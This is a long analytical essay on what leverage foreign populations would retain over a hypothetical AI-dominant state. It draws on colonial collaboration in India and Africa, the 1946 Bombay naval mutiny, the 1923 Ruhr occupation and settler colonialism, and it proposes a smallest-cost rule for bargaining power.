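# What an AI-dominant power would still need from other countries

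## How being needed gives foreigners leverage over a stronger power

Empires have usually governed large populations with few of their own people. They needed local clerks, soldiers, police and chiefs to do most of the work, which gave those locals leverage. Progress in artificial intelligence (AI) could produce a ruler that doesn't need them. An AI-dominant power is a state, or a bloc under one leadership, whose lead in AI gives it a decisive economic and military advantage over all others. None exists today. If one arose, and machines did the work of its clerks and soldiers, other countries would have to find leverage elsewhere, in their raw materials and territory, markets, data, acceptance of its acts as lawful, or willingness to keep the peace.

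### A thousand officials and 300 million people

British India is the standard example of rule by a small foreign staff. The Indian Civil Service, which filled the senior posts of the colonial administration after 1858, never had more than 1,200 members, according to History Today's *Administering India*, and until the twentieth century the great majority were British. *Bandits, canals, lawsuits and plagues of locusts*, The Independent's review of Clive Dewey's book on the service, gives a figure of no more than 1,000 officers for more than 300 million Indians, or about one for every 300,000 people.

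Wider definitions give larger numbers. Macmillan's *The Evolution of British Rule*, a textbook chapter, counts fewer than 3,500 top officials in 1900, presumably because it includes senior men outside the Service. Open's *The colonial core of the steel frame* counts all 168,000 Britons in the country in 1931, of whom 60,000 served in the army and police and 4,000 in civil government. Even by that count, the British were never more than about one in two thousand of the population.

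A small number of British people ruled India's much larger population partly through fear. The historian D. A. Washbrook, whose essay the London Review of Books praised in its review of *The Oxford History of the British Empire*, describes a deliberate show of force in nineteenth-century India. The British spread garrisons across the country so that Indians would see them, punished the slightest disorder as though it were the start of a revolt, and sent soldiers to ordinary civil business such as collecting revenue. But this policy needed soldiers, and most of them were Indians. When these troops, the sepoys, rebelled in 1857, the rising spread quickly through northern and central India. Macmillan recounts that the British crushed it and afterwards ruled more tightly, but they kept recruiting Indian soldiers.

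### Robinson's theory of collaboration

In 1972 the British historian Ronald Robinson published an essay, "Non-European Foundations of European Imperialism: Sketch for a Theory of Collaboration", which put this dependence at the center of an explanation of empire. Robinson uses "collaborator" to mean a local person or group that works for or with a foreign ruler, willingly or not, and the word carries no moral judgment. Unlike earlier theorists, who had looked for the causes of imperialism in Europe, he looked at the colonies. He asked how "a handful of European pro-consuls" manipulated the varied societies of Africa and Asia, and how small nationalist elites later persuaded them to leave. *Cooperation and Empire*, by Bührer, Eichmann and colleagues, summarizes his theory as the claim that local people helped to create empires, kept them going with their help, and had a part in their end.

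Robinson also applied the idea beyond outright colonies. Attard explains in *Informal Empire* (2022) that collaboration made "informal empire" workable too. The term refers to British influence, sometimes amounting to control, in places where Britain claimed no sovereignty. This matters for the AI case because an AI-dominant power might never annex another country.

The theory starts from the conqueror's shortage of manpower. The historians Jane Burbank and Frederick Cooper, whom Bührer and colleagues quote, write that rulers "could never send out enough governors, generals and tax collectors" to run what they had taken. The conqueror therefore depends on people who already have local authority and know the local politics and revenue system, and those people want something in return. The Nizam of Hyderabad, who ruled a formally independent state in southern India, cooperated with the British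 in the late eighteenth century on condition that they provide troops he could use against his Indian adversaries. When such arrangements decay, the empire decays too. In the late nineteenth century colonial governments replaced chiefs and other traditional collaborators with a bureaucracy and lost touch with their subjects, which Bührer and colleagues count among the main causes of decolonization.

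Bührer and colleagues partly concede that it is close to a truism to say a few people cannot rule many without help. Their verdict is mixed on the stronger claim that the ruler's need gave the helpers bargaining power. Colonial states stayed relatively weak, which left local people some room for maneuver even in very unequal relationships. Yet when cooperation failed, the state usually tried to enforce it with violence, and it often bargained with one class while using brute force against another. They also fault Robinson for attending mainly to elites, and one of their own examples shows why that is a serious gap. Ghulam Husain Khan, from a family of officials under the Mughal emperors and the rulers of Bengal, had a bargain with the British that most Bengalis did not. He offered his services to the East India Company in the 1770s while describing in detail how its misgovernment was draining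 Bengal of wealth, harming the local nobility and the mass of the people.

Western Kenya between 1894 and 1908 is a sharper test because Britain still needed African allies as the terms of those alliances changed. *African Resistance to the Imposition of Colonialism* (Ross 1979) reviews John Lonsdale's study of the British conquest there, which divides it into stages. At first the British had to work closely with African allies. They then gained enough control over the region's external relations to choose which allies to support, though they still demanded little. A mutiny by their Sudanese mercenaries interrupted this stage, and the British presence in eastern Kenya almost disappeared for a time, which suggests how thin it had been. Once the British recovered, they began to press for labor and clashed with many former allies, so they had to recruit more collaborators and make many separate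 local settlements. In the last stage, African leaders who had once raided other groups as Britain's allies were coercing their own people as its subordinates.

So the British used more African collaborators at the end than at the beginning, and each had less say. The British needed collaborators as a group, but this did not protect individuals, whom they could pick, support or drop one at a time. Ross also cites the historian Terence Ranger's point that nearly every African state looked for some basis on which to work with the Europeans, and nearly every one had interests or values it would defend by revolt if it had to. African states therefore can't be neatly divided into those that collaborated and those that fought, and the ability to revolt gave them much of their bargaining power as allies.

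### Partial and full automation

In Kenya the British weakened their allies by finding more allies, and machines could have the same effect without new allies. Broad automation means that AI and robots can do most work, including administration, policing and fighting, more cheaply than people. It may well arrive unevenly, so it helps to distinguish a partial case, in which only office work is automated, from a full case, in which physical work is too. In the partial case the ruler of a colony like India could dismiss its clerks, interpreters and tax assessors but would still need constables, soldiers, porters and miners. It would need fewer constables, though, since software that watches cameras and reads messages lets one constable do the work of several. In the full case it could dismiss nearly all of these workers.

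In late 2026, AI systems write software and carry out long desk tasks with little supervision, but robots still fail at housework almost as often as they succeed. According to Salvador's *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (2026), the Californian company Figure reported in September that its humanoid robots had completed 56 percent of trials in 30 homes that were new to them. The robots had to tidy living rooms, fold towels and make beds, and a trial counted as a success only if the robot finished the whole task. A model trained without the company's data on human behavior managed 9 percent, so progress has been quick, but a 56 percent success rate is still too low for police work. Cloth is hard for factory robots too. People's Daily Online's *China's humanoid robots face their real test on the factory floor* (2026) describes separating two pieces of fabric as a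 demanding test, because the robot distorts the material if it uses too much force and fails to grip it if it uses too little.

There are also still few humanoid robots. *Humanoid robot shipments top 22,000 in 1H26 as industrial use gains ground* (Yu, 2026) reports more than 22,000 shipments in the first half of 2026, and *What is a humanoid robot?* (Modern Robotics, 2026) cites an estimate of 16,500 for the third quarter. The two counts may not use the same definition, but together they come to roughly 38,500, fewer than the 60,000 Britons who served in India's army and police in 1931, who could do little without far larger numbers of Indians. However, humanoids are only one kind of robot, and an armed drone does not need hands. The third-quarter figure was also more than four times that of a year earlier, so the present stock is a poor guide to the next decade.

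One rough measure of how close a country is to dominance is its computing power, or compute, meaning the specialized chips that train and run AI models. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates from customs records and other data that 72 percent of the AI compute added since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including the chips that China makes itself. By Epoch AI's count, five American firms (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. Chinese companies held just over 5 percent, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*. That last figure leaves out smuggled chips, which make up roughly a third of all the compute China has, by Epoch AI's middle estimate.

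These shares show a commanding American lead in one ingredient, which does not make the United States an AI-dominant power. Almost all the humanoid robots now shipping come from China, according to Modern Robotics, so the United States is behind in the machines that would do the physical work. The chips themselves also come from abroad. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, fabricates almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*.

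### When need becomes leverage

Leverage is the ability to win better treatment by threatening to withhold something or cause harm. It matters most to an outside population, meaning people whom the dominant power affects or rules but who have no vote or other formal say in its government. Citizens can vote a government out, but outsiders have to rely on leverage or on the power's scruples. Scruples may restrain the power a good deal, but outsiders do not control them, and a new government may not share them.

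The Kenyan case suggests that need by itself is too little. For outsiders to have leverage through something they supply, four conditions have to hold:

1. The power needs the thing, so that going without it would hurt.
2. The power cannot easily get the thing elsewhere or make it.
3. The people who hold it can act together to withhold it.
4. Taking it by force, and keeping it in use afterwards, would cost a great deal.

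The British needed African allies throughout, but those allies were no longer scarce once the British could choose among them. The allies had also never been very united, since they came to terms with the British place by place.

Concessions go to whoever holds what the stronger power needs. Clerks hold their own labor, and if they strike together they can ask for pay, promotion or political rights. A government holds territory, export licenses and its vote in international bodies, which it may trade for something its people want or for help in staying in office. A firm such as TSMC holds know-how and factories, and would naturally ask for a good price. A country can therefore be indispensable to an AI-dominant power while most of its inhabitants gain nothing, much as most Bengalis gained nothing from Khan's appointment. Labor was unusual because very large numbers of people held it, and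 a ruler who wanted it had to deal, however harshly, with them or with someone they would follow.

### The smallest-cost rule

How much can outsiders get? Suppose they threaten to withhold something unless the power treats them better. The power has three ways to refuse. It can go without the thing and bear the loss. It can pay the replacement cost, which is the money and delay involved in getting the same thing elsewhere or making it. Or it can pay the seizure cost, the price of taking the thing by force and keeping it in use, which includes the costs of resistance and of lost recognition (recognition being the acceptance by other governments that a state, border or act of rule is lawful). A power that calculates sensibly will compare these and will not concede more than its cheapest way of refusing would cost. So:

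*the most outsiders can extract = the smallest of (cost of doing without, replacement cost, seizure cost)*

Unity, one of the four conditions, matters because it raises the replacement cost. If a tenth of the clerks strike, the ruler can spread their work among the rest at almost no cost. The ruler faces the cost of replacing the whole body only if nearly all of them strike.

Two illustrations, with invented numbers in arbitrary units, show how the rule works:

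| Illustration | Doing without | Replacement cost | Seizure cost | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A mineral | 100 | 60 | 25 | 25 |
| Skilled clerks, before AI | 100 | 80 | 70 | 70 |
| Skilled clerks, after AI | 100 | 5 | 70 | 5 |

The mineral is very valuable to the power and fairly hard to find elsewhere, but its owners can get at most 25 for it, because at 26 the power would find it cheaper to seize the mine. That limit would stay at 25 even if a rival deposit cut the cost of replacing the mineral from 60 to 40. The owners' leverage depends on the cost of seizing the mine, so neither the mineral's importance nor their share of world supply is a good measure of it.

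The clerks start with more leverage. Forcing skilled people to work takes guards and overseers and tends to produce slow, careless or dishonest work, so the seizure cost is high. The replacement cost is also high, because substitutes must be trained or imported. The clerks' limit is 70, nearly three times that of the mineral's owners, although the power values the mineral and the paperwork equally. When AI learns to do the paperwork, the replacement cost drops to 5 and the limit drops with it. The clerks then lose almost all their leverage, even though the paperwork is as necessary as before and they are just as hard to coerce.

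The rule sets an upper limit, and outsiders may get much less. Withholding hurts them too, and the side with fewer reserves may have to give in first. Leverage also changes over time. If a country would feel the lack of an ore within a month but need five years to open a new mine, the ore's owners have leverage now but will have less later. The stronger power also acts on its own estimate of its options, which may be wrong. If it greatly underestimates how much it would lose by seizing the ore, it may invade instead of making a concession.

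### Resistance, recognition and threats of harm

Resistance and lost recognition give foreigners leverage partly by raising the cost of seizing the other things the power needs. A mine needs a road, a port, a power supply and peaceful surroundings. The power pays more for each ton of ore if the people nearby sabotage the road or practice non-cooperation (organized, unarmed refusal to work, pay, trade or obey, which Indian nationalists used against the British). If other governments refuse to accept the seizure as lawful, they may refuse to buy the ore or may penalize those who do. In the mineral example, resistance that doubled the seizure cost from 25 to 50 would double what the owners could extract from the power. Resistance that raised it to 200 would raise that limit only to 60, because above 60 the power would rather buy from somebody else.

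The same resistance adds nothing to the clerks' leverage after AI. If the cost of forcing them to work rose from 70 to 700, the limit would still be 5. Resistance can therefore strengthen leverage over things that are hard to replace and open to seizure, such as land and minerals, but it does little for labor that machines can do. Automation can also weaken the owners of a mineral. If robots could guard the mine, repair the road and dig the ore, the seizure cost might fall from 25 to 10, and the owners' limit would fall with it, even if no one had found another deposit.

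Outsiders can also threaten harm unrelated to trade. They can attack the power's citizens or networks, shelter its enemies, or offer a rival a base. Here too, the power will concede no more than it would lose from the expected harm or from preventing it, whichever is less. Prevention could mean defending itself or disarming whoever makes the threat. The power also has to believe that the harm will stop if it concedes. A government in control of its own forces can promise that fairly convincingly. A scattered population with many armed groups may be able to do a great deal of damage but be unable to call it off, which makes it hard to bargain with.

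Threats of this kind may be the only leverage left to people who have nothing the power wants, and the power won't necessarily ignore such people. *The foundations of European Expansion and Dominion: An Equilibrium model* (2010) treats imperialism as a response to disparities of power. On this account, a large enough gap is itself a temptation that some people will always try to exploit, and they will find reasons or justifications for doing so, from crude greed to more high-minded ones. If that is right, an AI-dominant power could decide to rule a country even if it didn't need the country's workers, ore or markets.

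## What colonized peoples gained when empires needed their labor

Colonial rulers needed local people, and how much those people gained from that need is a benchmark for the leverage foreigners might have over an AI-dominant power through ore, markets or anything else. The gains were modest overall. Chiefs and princes often won money, office and a good deal of freedom to run their own affairs, but most other people gained little, and some starved.

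### The work that collaborators did

Empires' dependence on local people began with conquest. In *Networks of Domination*, which has a chapter on the conquest of India, MacDonald (2014) argues that European states did best where they could recruit local collaborators and exploit divisions among the elites of the society they were attacking. European armies of the nineteenth century usually had better guns than their opponents, but if he is right, the guns did not decide the outcome, and collaborators supplied something that the guns did not. Conquerors would also have found the most help where local elites were most divided, so the people who could help them most were often too divided to bargain well as a group.

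To collect taxes, a colonial government needed people who knew who farmed which field, what it yielded and who was hiding grain. British magistrates needed interpreters to understand most of the witnesses they heard. Constables and village watchmen kept order and passed on rumors, which made up much of the government's intelligence. Soldiers recruited in the colony garrisoned it and fought abroad. More than two million Indians served in the Second World War alone.

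Force was a poor substitute for most of this. Soldiers can burn a village that has not paid its taxes, but they cannot easily tell whether it is hiding grain or its crop has failed. If they punish both alike, nobody gains by being honest. Padró i Miquel and Yared, in *The Political Economy of Indirect Control*, model a government with a similar problem. It wants to prevent riots, crime or tax evasion, but a local agent is better at preventing them. The government can intervene with force, but this harms both sides, so it has a reason to leave the work to the agent. It also cannot commit to keeping its promises, and the agent has to take that into account.

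In tax collection, the agent's main advantage was information. Garfias and Sellars (2021) argue that a ruler who cannot observe local economic conditions may do better by giving tax collectors autonomy, since this encourages them to perform well. As the ruler learns to observe those conditions, it can catch and punish underperforming collectors, keep more of the revenue and appoint its own officials. On this account, the collector supplied knowledge as well as labor. Satellite images and software that reads every ledger could therefore deprive such people of their leverage some time before robots could do the rest of their work.

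### What chiefs and princes got

Most empires mixed indirect rule, through local rulers who kept some of their own authority, with direct rule, through the empire's own officials. Under indirect rule, a cooperative chief or prince typically kept his office, his courts and a share of the taxes, and he could call on imperial troops if his subjects rebelled. In northern Nigeria, the British placed themselves above the existing hierarchy of Fulani emirs, who gave up control of foreign relations but often gained power over their own people. Several hundred Indian princes kept their thrones on broadly similar terms. *Stabilization Lessons from the British Empire* (2022) even says that a colony under indirect rule could develop politically more like an independent state than like a directly ruled territory.

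Rulers who already had a working state tended to get the best terms. Gerring, Ziblatt and colleagues (2011) argue in *An Institutional Theory of Direct and Indirect Rule* that the more centralized a subject society was beforehand, the more indirectly the stronger power was likely to rule it, other things being equal. They test this on the age of imperialism and on present-day nation-states. The pattern has at least two possible explanations. A king with obedient officials can deliver a whole territory in one agreement, which is convenient for an empire short of staff. He can also threaten to refuse on behalf of the whole territory. Only the threat is leverage in the strict sense, and the pattern alone doesn't show which mattered more.

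Müller-Crepon's *Continuity or Change?* (2020) finds the same tendency in local records from eight British colonies. Where centralized institutions already existed, the British spent less administrative effort and handed more power to local authorities. The African Economic History Network's shorter account of the research, also titled *Continuity or Change?*, mentions Buganda and the Fulani emirates. Areas with these institutions had larger districts, fewer colonial administrators and higher-ranking chiefs, who controlled bigger treasuries. Elsewhere, a chief's authority might come entirely from his British appointment, as it did for the "warrant chiefs" whom people scorned in southeastern Nigeria. Such chiefs could hardly gain leverage over the British by threatening to resign.

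France made fewer bargains of this kind. Müller-Crepon finds that French colonization ended the ruling lines of seven in ten precolonial states, twice the proportion under the British. The French had more administrators, which fits the smallest-cost rule because a ruler with staff to spare can more easily refuse a chief's demands. But they also had a republican ideology and a centralized model of government, and officials who disliked kings on principle might have removed them whatever the consequences. The comparison with Britain can't separate the effect of having more administrators from the effect of ideology and centralized government.

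*On the Origins of Direct Rule*, which studies armed groups and village chiefs in eastern Congo, suggests that these bargains undermine themselves. An armed group relies on a chief most where his power over the villagers is greatest relative to its own. The chief then works to make the villagers see the group as legitimate, which helps it collect more taxes itself and replace him as judge. The study concludes that indirect rule is temporary and that rulers abandon it once they have the skill to replace local elites.

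British Africa is a partial exception, because between the world wars colonial governments gave chiefs' administrations new treasuries, taxing powers, and responsibility for schools and clinics. This was cheap for the central government, and it shifted political activity from national questions to local ones. So a ruler that could take work back from its collaborators might still prefer to leave it with them, as long as they were cheaper than its own officials. Broad automation would presumably remove that cost advantage.

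### What peasants got

Britain's reliance on local princes could harm the princes' subjects. *Indirect Rule and Public Goods Provision*, a study of colonial India, argues that princes had weak incentives to provide public goods such as schools and roads because their authority kept the population down and made revolt less likely. Where the British governed directly, officials had a strong incentive to provide these goods because they feared violence and the loss of land and revenue. If this is correct, ordinary Indians gained more from being able to revolt than from Britain's need for their prince. The study describes only a tendency, and some princely states, including Travancore and Baroda, became well known for their schools.

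Peasants also had to do much of the work that their chiefs promised to the government. Chiefs in British Africa called out villagers for forced labor on roads and other public works. Colonial officials kept few records of this labor, partly because they wanted to appear to comply with international agreements against slavery.

Empires badly needed porters and road builders but treated them worse than clerks, because manual labor was much easier to compel. An overseer can see at a glance whether a man has dug his stretch of ditch, but not whether an interpreter has translated honestly. A government that needed many diggers therefore had a strong reason to force them to work, so its need for them made their treatment worse.

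### Non-cooperation in India, 1920–1922

Peasants and clerks could still try to withdraw their labor together, and in 1920 the Indian National Congress, the main nationalist party, set out to organize this across India. Mohandas Gandhi, who led the campaign, had argued for more than ten years that the British held India only because Indians helped them. Under the plan, Indians would first give back British titles and honors, boycott elections, leave government schools and law courts, and stop buying foreign cloth. Later, they would resign from government service, including the police and the army, and refuse to pay taxes. These later steps would have hurt the British most, but they were also the riskiest for the people who took them.

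The campaign never got that far. The government held back at first to avoid creating martyrs, then arrested many thousands of people in the winter of 1921–22. Students left their colleges and merchants gave up foreign cloth, but the great majority of clerks, policemen and soldiers stayed at work. In February 1922 a crowd at Chauri Chaura, a village in northern India, set fire to a police station and killed more than twenty Indian policemen who had gone on serving the British. Gandhi, who had insisted on non-violence, called off the campaign within days, before the planned mass refusal of taxes began. The government imprisoned him soon afterward.

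Independence came twenty-five years later, and some historians doubt that mass campaigns in general did much to bring it about. Gopal writes in *Excerpts From History Of The Freedom Movement In India* that the historian R. C. Majumdar thought even the Quit India movement of 1942, a later and angrier campaign, collapsed quickly and contributed little to independence. Defenders of the mass campaigns usually reply that they worked slowly, by teaching millions of people to defy the government and by making British rule look temporary. This slow effect is plausible, but nobody has a good way of measuring it. It is also different from leverage through labor. The British in 1922 did not have to find out what it would cost to replace their Indian staff, because most of them never left.

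### The naval mutiny of February 1946

In 1946 some of them did leave their posts. According to Meyer's *The Royal Indian Navy Mutiny of 1946*, the mutiny began at the *Talwar*, a naval establishment in Bombay that trained signal operators. Its British commander had called his men "sons of coolies", among other things, and on February 18 they began a hunger strike. About 1,100 men joined that day. Eleven more shore establishments joined the next day, and sailors took over some twenty ships in the harbor and raised Indian flags. Around 20,000 men eventually took part, though some estimates put the number below 15,000.

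Most of their nine demands concerned conditions of service. They wanted the same pay as British sailors, better food, disciplinary action against the commander, and quicker discharge with jobs afterwards. They also asked the government to release political prisoners and withdraw Indian troops from Indonesia. Meyer judges that nationalism was a secondary concern for most of the men and compares the affair to an industrial strike.

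The British responded with a small concession and a large threat. Admiral Godfrey, who commanded the navy, offered better food while the army surrounded the barracks. An account in Open says that the British cut off water and electricity to the barracks and that the sailors aimed their ships' guns at the Taj Mahal Hotel. On February 21 sailors and soldiers fought with rifles, machine guns and grenades. The soldiers, from a battalion of the Mahratta Regiment, were also Indian, and they obeyed their orders. The next day Godfrey demanded surrender and suggested that he would rather destroy the navy than let it fall into chaos.

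Godfrey could say this because the war was over. The navy had expanded hurriedly in the early 1940s and was now discharging men, and officers at the *Talwar* had been speeding up discharges, hoping to get rid of the troublemakers. The sailors stopped work when the navy had more of them than it wanted. A year or two earlier, with Japan still fighting, the same strike would have been much harder to ignore.

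The sailors counted on support from the nationalist leaders, who refused it. When the Communist Party called a *hartal*, a general closing of shops and workplaces, thousands of Bombay mill workers, railway clerks and students joined, Hindus and Muslims together. Troops fired machine guns into the crowds. An intelligence report from the next day listed 63 dead and 777 injured, while the Communist leader S. A. Dange accused the British of shooting 250 civilians. Congress and the Muslim League both opposed the *hartal* and urged the sailors to surrender, which they did on terms that Vallabhbhai Patel of Congress had arranged. According to Meyer, Congress knew that the British were leaving and did not want an armed rising to delay the transfer of power or exclude the party from the negotiations.

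The government imprisoned the men it considered ringleaders and discharged others. It also court-martialed the *Talwar*'s commander for his language. It treated many of the sailors more leniently than it had first intended, partly because the Bombay authorities were thinking about who would govern India next and feared that public trials would strengthen the socialists in Congress against Patel.

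Historians and journalists disagree sharply about how much the mutiny mattered. Meyer notes that earlier writers, citing William Roger Louis, have treated it as a point of no return for British rule, and *The Other Mutiny* says that it helped hasten independence. Lokmat Times' *1946 Royal Indian Navy Mutiny hastened India's Independence* describes the Cabinet Mission, the delegation of British ministers sent to India to negotiate the transfer of power, as a knee-jerk reaction announced barely 24 hours into the revolt.

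The dates make it unlikely that the strike prompted the mission. London announced the mission on February 19, when the strike was only starting to spread, and a government does not normally devise and approve a mission overnight because of a hunger strike at one naval school. Claude Auchinleck, the commander-in-chief in India, had already written to his commanding officers at New Year about a smooth change to self-rule. In his journal, the viceroy, Archibald Wavell, described February 19 as "a day of alarms but not excursions" and recorded that he had played 18 holes of golf.

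Arni looks for the cause in London. The India League, an anticolonial campaign group, pressed from 1942 for an assembly in which Indians would write their own constitution. Congress in India and the Labour Party in Britain took up the idea, and according to Arni it shaped the policy of the Labour government elected in 1945. That would put the main decision before the mutiny. Meyer thinks the mutiny's main effects came later, because its failure helped establish civilian control over independent India's armed forces and weakened the radical left. He cites the historian Daniel Marston, who holds that the mutiny had a negligible effect on military discipline. The mutiny may well have made British ministers keener to leave on schedule, but there is little support for the stronger claim that Indian sailors forced them out by refusing to serve.

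### The Ruhr in 1923

The best figures on a refusal to work for an occupier come from Europe. On January 11, 1923, French and Belgian troops occupied the Ruhr, Germany's main coal and steel district, because Germany had defaulted on its reparations for the First World War. *Ruhr Occupation* (Conan Fischer, 1914-1918-online, 2016) shows that coal was not the only aim, since the French premier, Raymond Poincaré, privately expected Germany to fall apart by the spring. But coal was the occupiers' stated aim, and they could not get it out without miners and railwaymen. The workers refused to serve them, officials and businesses then joined in, and the German government supported the idle mines and factories with public money.

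France and Belgium replaced as many staff as they could. During a rail strike, the French general put French railwaymen into selected stations, according to a January 30 cable in the Evening Post's *Left Bank of Rhine* (1923). He hoped junior German staff would work alongside them so that he would not have to bring in more Frenchmen. By early March, members of the British parliament were asking about a Franco-Belgian commission to run the railways of the whole occupied territory, according to Hansard (1923). The occupiers arrested and expelled officials who would not cooperate, and Century Ireland's *Tensions rise in the Ruhr as Germans opt for passive resistance* reports that their families had to follow within four days. EBSCO puts the eventual force at 75,000 troops, plus thousands of administrators, engineers and railway workers.

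A parliamentary answer in Hansard gives monthly figures for the coal. The table combines what Germany still delivered to France, Belgium and Luxembourg with what the occupiers took for themselves, which is an estimate from French and Belgian sources. It omits Italy because Germany kept supplying it for most of the year.

| Month | Tons of coal received | Share of 1922 monthly average |
|---|---|---|
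| 1922 average | 1,297,000 | 100% |
| January 1923 | 624,000 | 48% |
| February | 96,000 | 7% |
| March | 84,000 | 6% |
| April | 291,000 | 22% |
| May | 523,000 | 40% |
| June | 706,000 | 54% |
| July | 664,000 | 51% |
| August | 530,000 | 41% |
| September | 547,000 | 42% |
| October | 561,000 | 43% |
| November | 843,000 | 65% |
| December | 1,056,000 | 81% |
| January 1924 | 1,264,000 | 97% |
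| February | 1,399,000 | 108% |
| March | 1,810,000 | 140% |
| April | 2,043,000 | 157% |

The refusal worked very well for two months. Then the occupiers got better at doing without German help, and by June they were getting more than half of the 1922 supply. The figures don't separate newly mined coal from coal already heaped at the pits, which soldiers could load without miners. If much of the June coal came from heaps, the occupiers had replaced the railwaymen more successfully than the miners. From February to September the three countries received about 3.4 million tons of very expensive coal, a third of what they would have received at the 1922 rate.

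The Germans gave in first, though. The occupiers had closed the border between the Ruhr and the rest of Germany, which damaged the district's economy and disrupted its food supply. Families in unoccupied Germany took in 300,000 starving children. Tax receipts fell while the government kept paying for the idle mines and factories, which ruined the public finances and the currency. By August there were food riots across the Ruhr and hints that some people there might come to terms with the occupiers. A new chancellor, Gustav Stresemann, ended the resistance on September 26. Coal deliveries hardly changed in October, then rose quickly and passed the 1922 average in February 1924. An earlier answer in Hansard (1924), whose figures include Italy, gives monthly averages of 547,700 tons during the resistance and 996,400 in the four months after it.

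Although France won, it derived little material benefit from the occupation, according to Fischer's article in 1914-1918-online. Its finances deteriorated, and it turned for help to Britain and the United States, neither of which wanted France to dominate Europe. The resulting Dawes Report recommended that Germany resume its payments on condition that France leave the Ruhr. The miners had helped bring about the withdrawal by making the occupation expensive, but it also took the involvement of two other great powers. An AI-dominant power would, by definition, have no equals it might have to ask for a loan.

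The strikers in the Ruhr had advantages that colonized peoples seldom had. They were skilled and well organized, their employers backed them, and a national treasury supported them. They held out for eight and a half months, whereas the Bombay *hartal* of 1946 lasted about two days.

### Famine and massacre under rulers who needed workers

Being needed did not keep people safe, even when the need was greatest. More than a million Indians served overseas for Britain in the First World War. In April 1919, five months after the war ended, a British officer at Amritsar ordered Indian and Nepali soldiers to fire on an unarmed crowd in a walled garden, and by the official count they killed 379 people. In 1943, while Britain was relying on a huge Indian army to fight Japan, a famine in Bengal killed roughly two to three million people.

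The Bengal famine fits the smallest-cost rule well. The authorities gave priority to feeding Calcutta, where the war effort needed factory workers, officials and police. Most of those who died were rural people, many of them landless laborers whose work the government hardly needed. The famine therefore partly supports the idea that being needed protects people, but the protection went to particular workers rather than to Indians in general.

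The British switched allies elsewhere in Africa, as they had in western Kenya. After the kingdom of Asante, in what is now Ghana, resisted them, they strengthened its rivals by giving them land and authority. When the Nigerian city of Ibadan would not cooperate, they tried to restore the supremacy of its neighbor Oyo. The sailors at Bombay were in a similar position, since the Mahrattas would still fight them.

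### Need and other possible causes

These cases are weak grounds for a general rule. Historians remember Bombay and the Ruhr because people there refused openly. They know much less about clerks who got raises by hinting that they might leave, or districts where officials never tried a new tax because the headmen would have obstructed it. If labor leverage mostly worked quietly, the famous confrontations understate it. The cases can also overstate it. Rulers who had well-organized states before the conquest usually had soldiers and loyal subjects as well, so some of the autonomy they seem to have received in return for administrative help may have been granted to avoid a war.

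A better test would be a case where the ruler's position changed in a way the ruler did not choose, and colonial Mexico comes close. Garfias and Sellars describe how, after the conquest, the Spanish Crown relied on local elites to control the country and in exchange let them take taxes and labor from the population under grants called *encomiendas*. Most holders were Spanish conquerors and their heirs, so they were not collaborators in Robinson's sense, but the Crown depended on them in much the same way. Disease then killed a very large part of the indigenous population. Comparing parts of Mexico in the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries, Garfias and Sellars find support for the view that rapid population decline made it easier for the Crown to rule directly. With fewer people, there was less danger of a general rebellion, and the local elites had less reason to fight for their position.

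The deaths changed several things, including how much there was to tax, so even this case can't isolate the effect of any one of them. But it suggests that the elites had bargaining power partly because they kept a large and possibly rebellious population under control for the Crown. When most of those people died, the Crown could manage without the elites.

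## What happened where empires wanted land or minerals but not local workers

For about 150 years, the Native nations around the Great Lakes of North America bargained on fairly even terms with European empires that needed them as hunters and allies. After the War of 1812, the United States wanted the land and needed few hunters and no allies there. The nations lost most of their bargaining power within a generation. An AI-dominant power with full automation might likewise have plenty of use for other countries' land or ore and hardly any for their labor.

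### The Great Lakes before and after 1815

Richard White's 1991 book *The Middle Ground* describes the country around the upper Great Lakes between 1650 and 1815. Neither Native peoples nor Europeans could dominate it, so each side adapted to the other's ways of trading, making alliances and settling disputes. In reading notes on the book, also titled *The Middle Ground*, Blevins lists White's conditions for this kind of arrangement: state authority is weak or absent, power is fairly evenly balanced, neither side can get its way by force, and each wants something from the other, such as trade goods.

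The French wanted furs, and warriors to help them against the British. In return, French governors gave presents every year, mediated between quarreling villages, and often accepted gifts as compensation for a killing where French law called for an execution. Britain drove France out of the region in 1760, and its commander, Jeffery Amherst, then cut the presents because the Native nations no longer had a rival empire to turn to. In 1763 warriors from many of these nations, including the Ottawa leader Pontiac, captured most of the smaller British forts around the lakes. Britain then went back to giving presents, which secured peace as well as furs.

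That changed after 1815. In the Treaty of Ghent, which ended the War of 1812, Britain dropped its demand for a separate Native territory between Canada and the United States, and many Native people felt abandoned. According to the National Park Service's *Re-drawing the Line*, British trade was also shifting from furs, supplied largely by Native people, to grain and raw materials. The Americans had expelled the British and saw little need for Native military allies.

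Two of White's conditions failed at about the same time, which makes the case hard to interpret. The number of settlers in Ohio grew from about 45,000 in 1800 to about 230,000 in 1810, so the Americans were becoming more able to use force just as they stopped needing allies. The fur trade is a clue to which mattered more. The American Fur Company still needed Native hunters and bought pelts from them for another two or three decades, but this did little to restrain a government whose voters wanted farms, and the hunters' nations lost most of their land in those same years.

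Native nations had been valuable as allies because two empires were competing for the region. Countries that the United States and China both court today have a similar advantage, and they would lose much of it if one of the two became dominant.

### Settlers who wanted land

The Australian historian Patrick Wolfe argued in *Settler colonialism and the elimination of the native* (2006) that settler colonialism is "inherently eliminatory but not invariably genocidal." An essay on Indigenous Australians published by E-International Relations explains the economic side of his theory: some colonies make money by exploiting the society they conquer, so they have to preserve it, whereas settlers want the land itself and mean to stay, and the people already there are in the way.

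Elimination, in Wolfe's sense, includes more than killing. In an interview, The Pinky Show's *What is settler colonialism?*, he counted assimilation as a way of getting rid of native people by turning them into settlers. He also pointed out that the settlement of North America went together with the enslavement of Africans, whom settlers imported to work the land they had taken from native people. American rules about ancestry fit this account. A child with any known African ancestor usually counted as black, which under slavery gave owners more workers. But officials often required a minimum share of Native ancestry to count someone as Indian, which reduced the number of people with a claim to land.

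However, if expulsion, confinement to reserves and assimilation all count as elimination, it is hard to think of an outcome that would prove Wolfe wrong. It is easier to test the narrower claim that settlers who need native workers will remove fewer people than settlers who don't.

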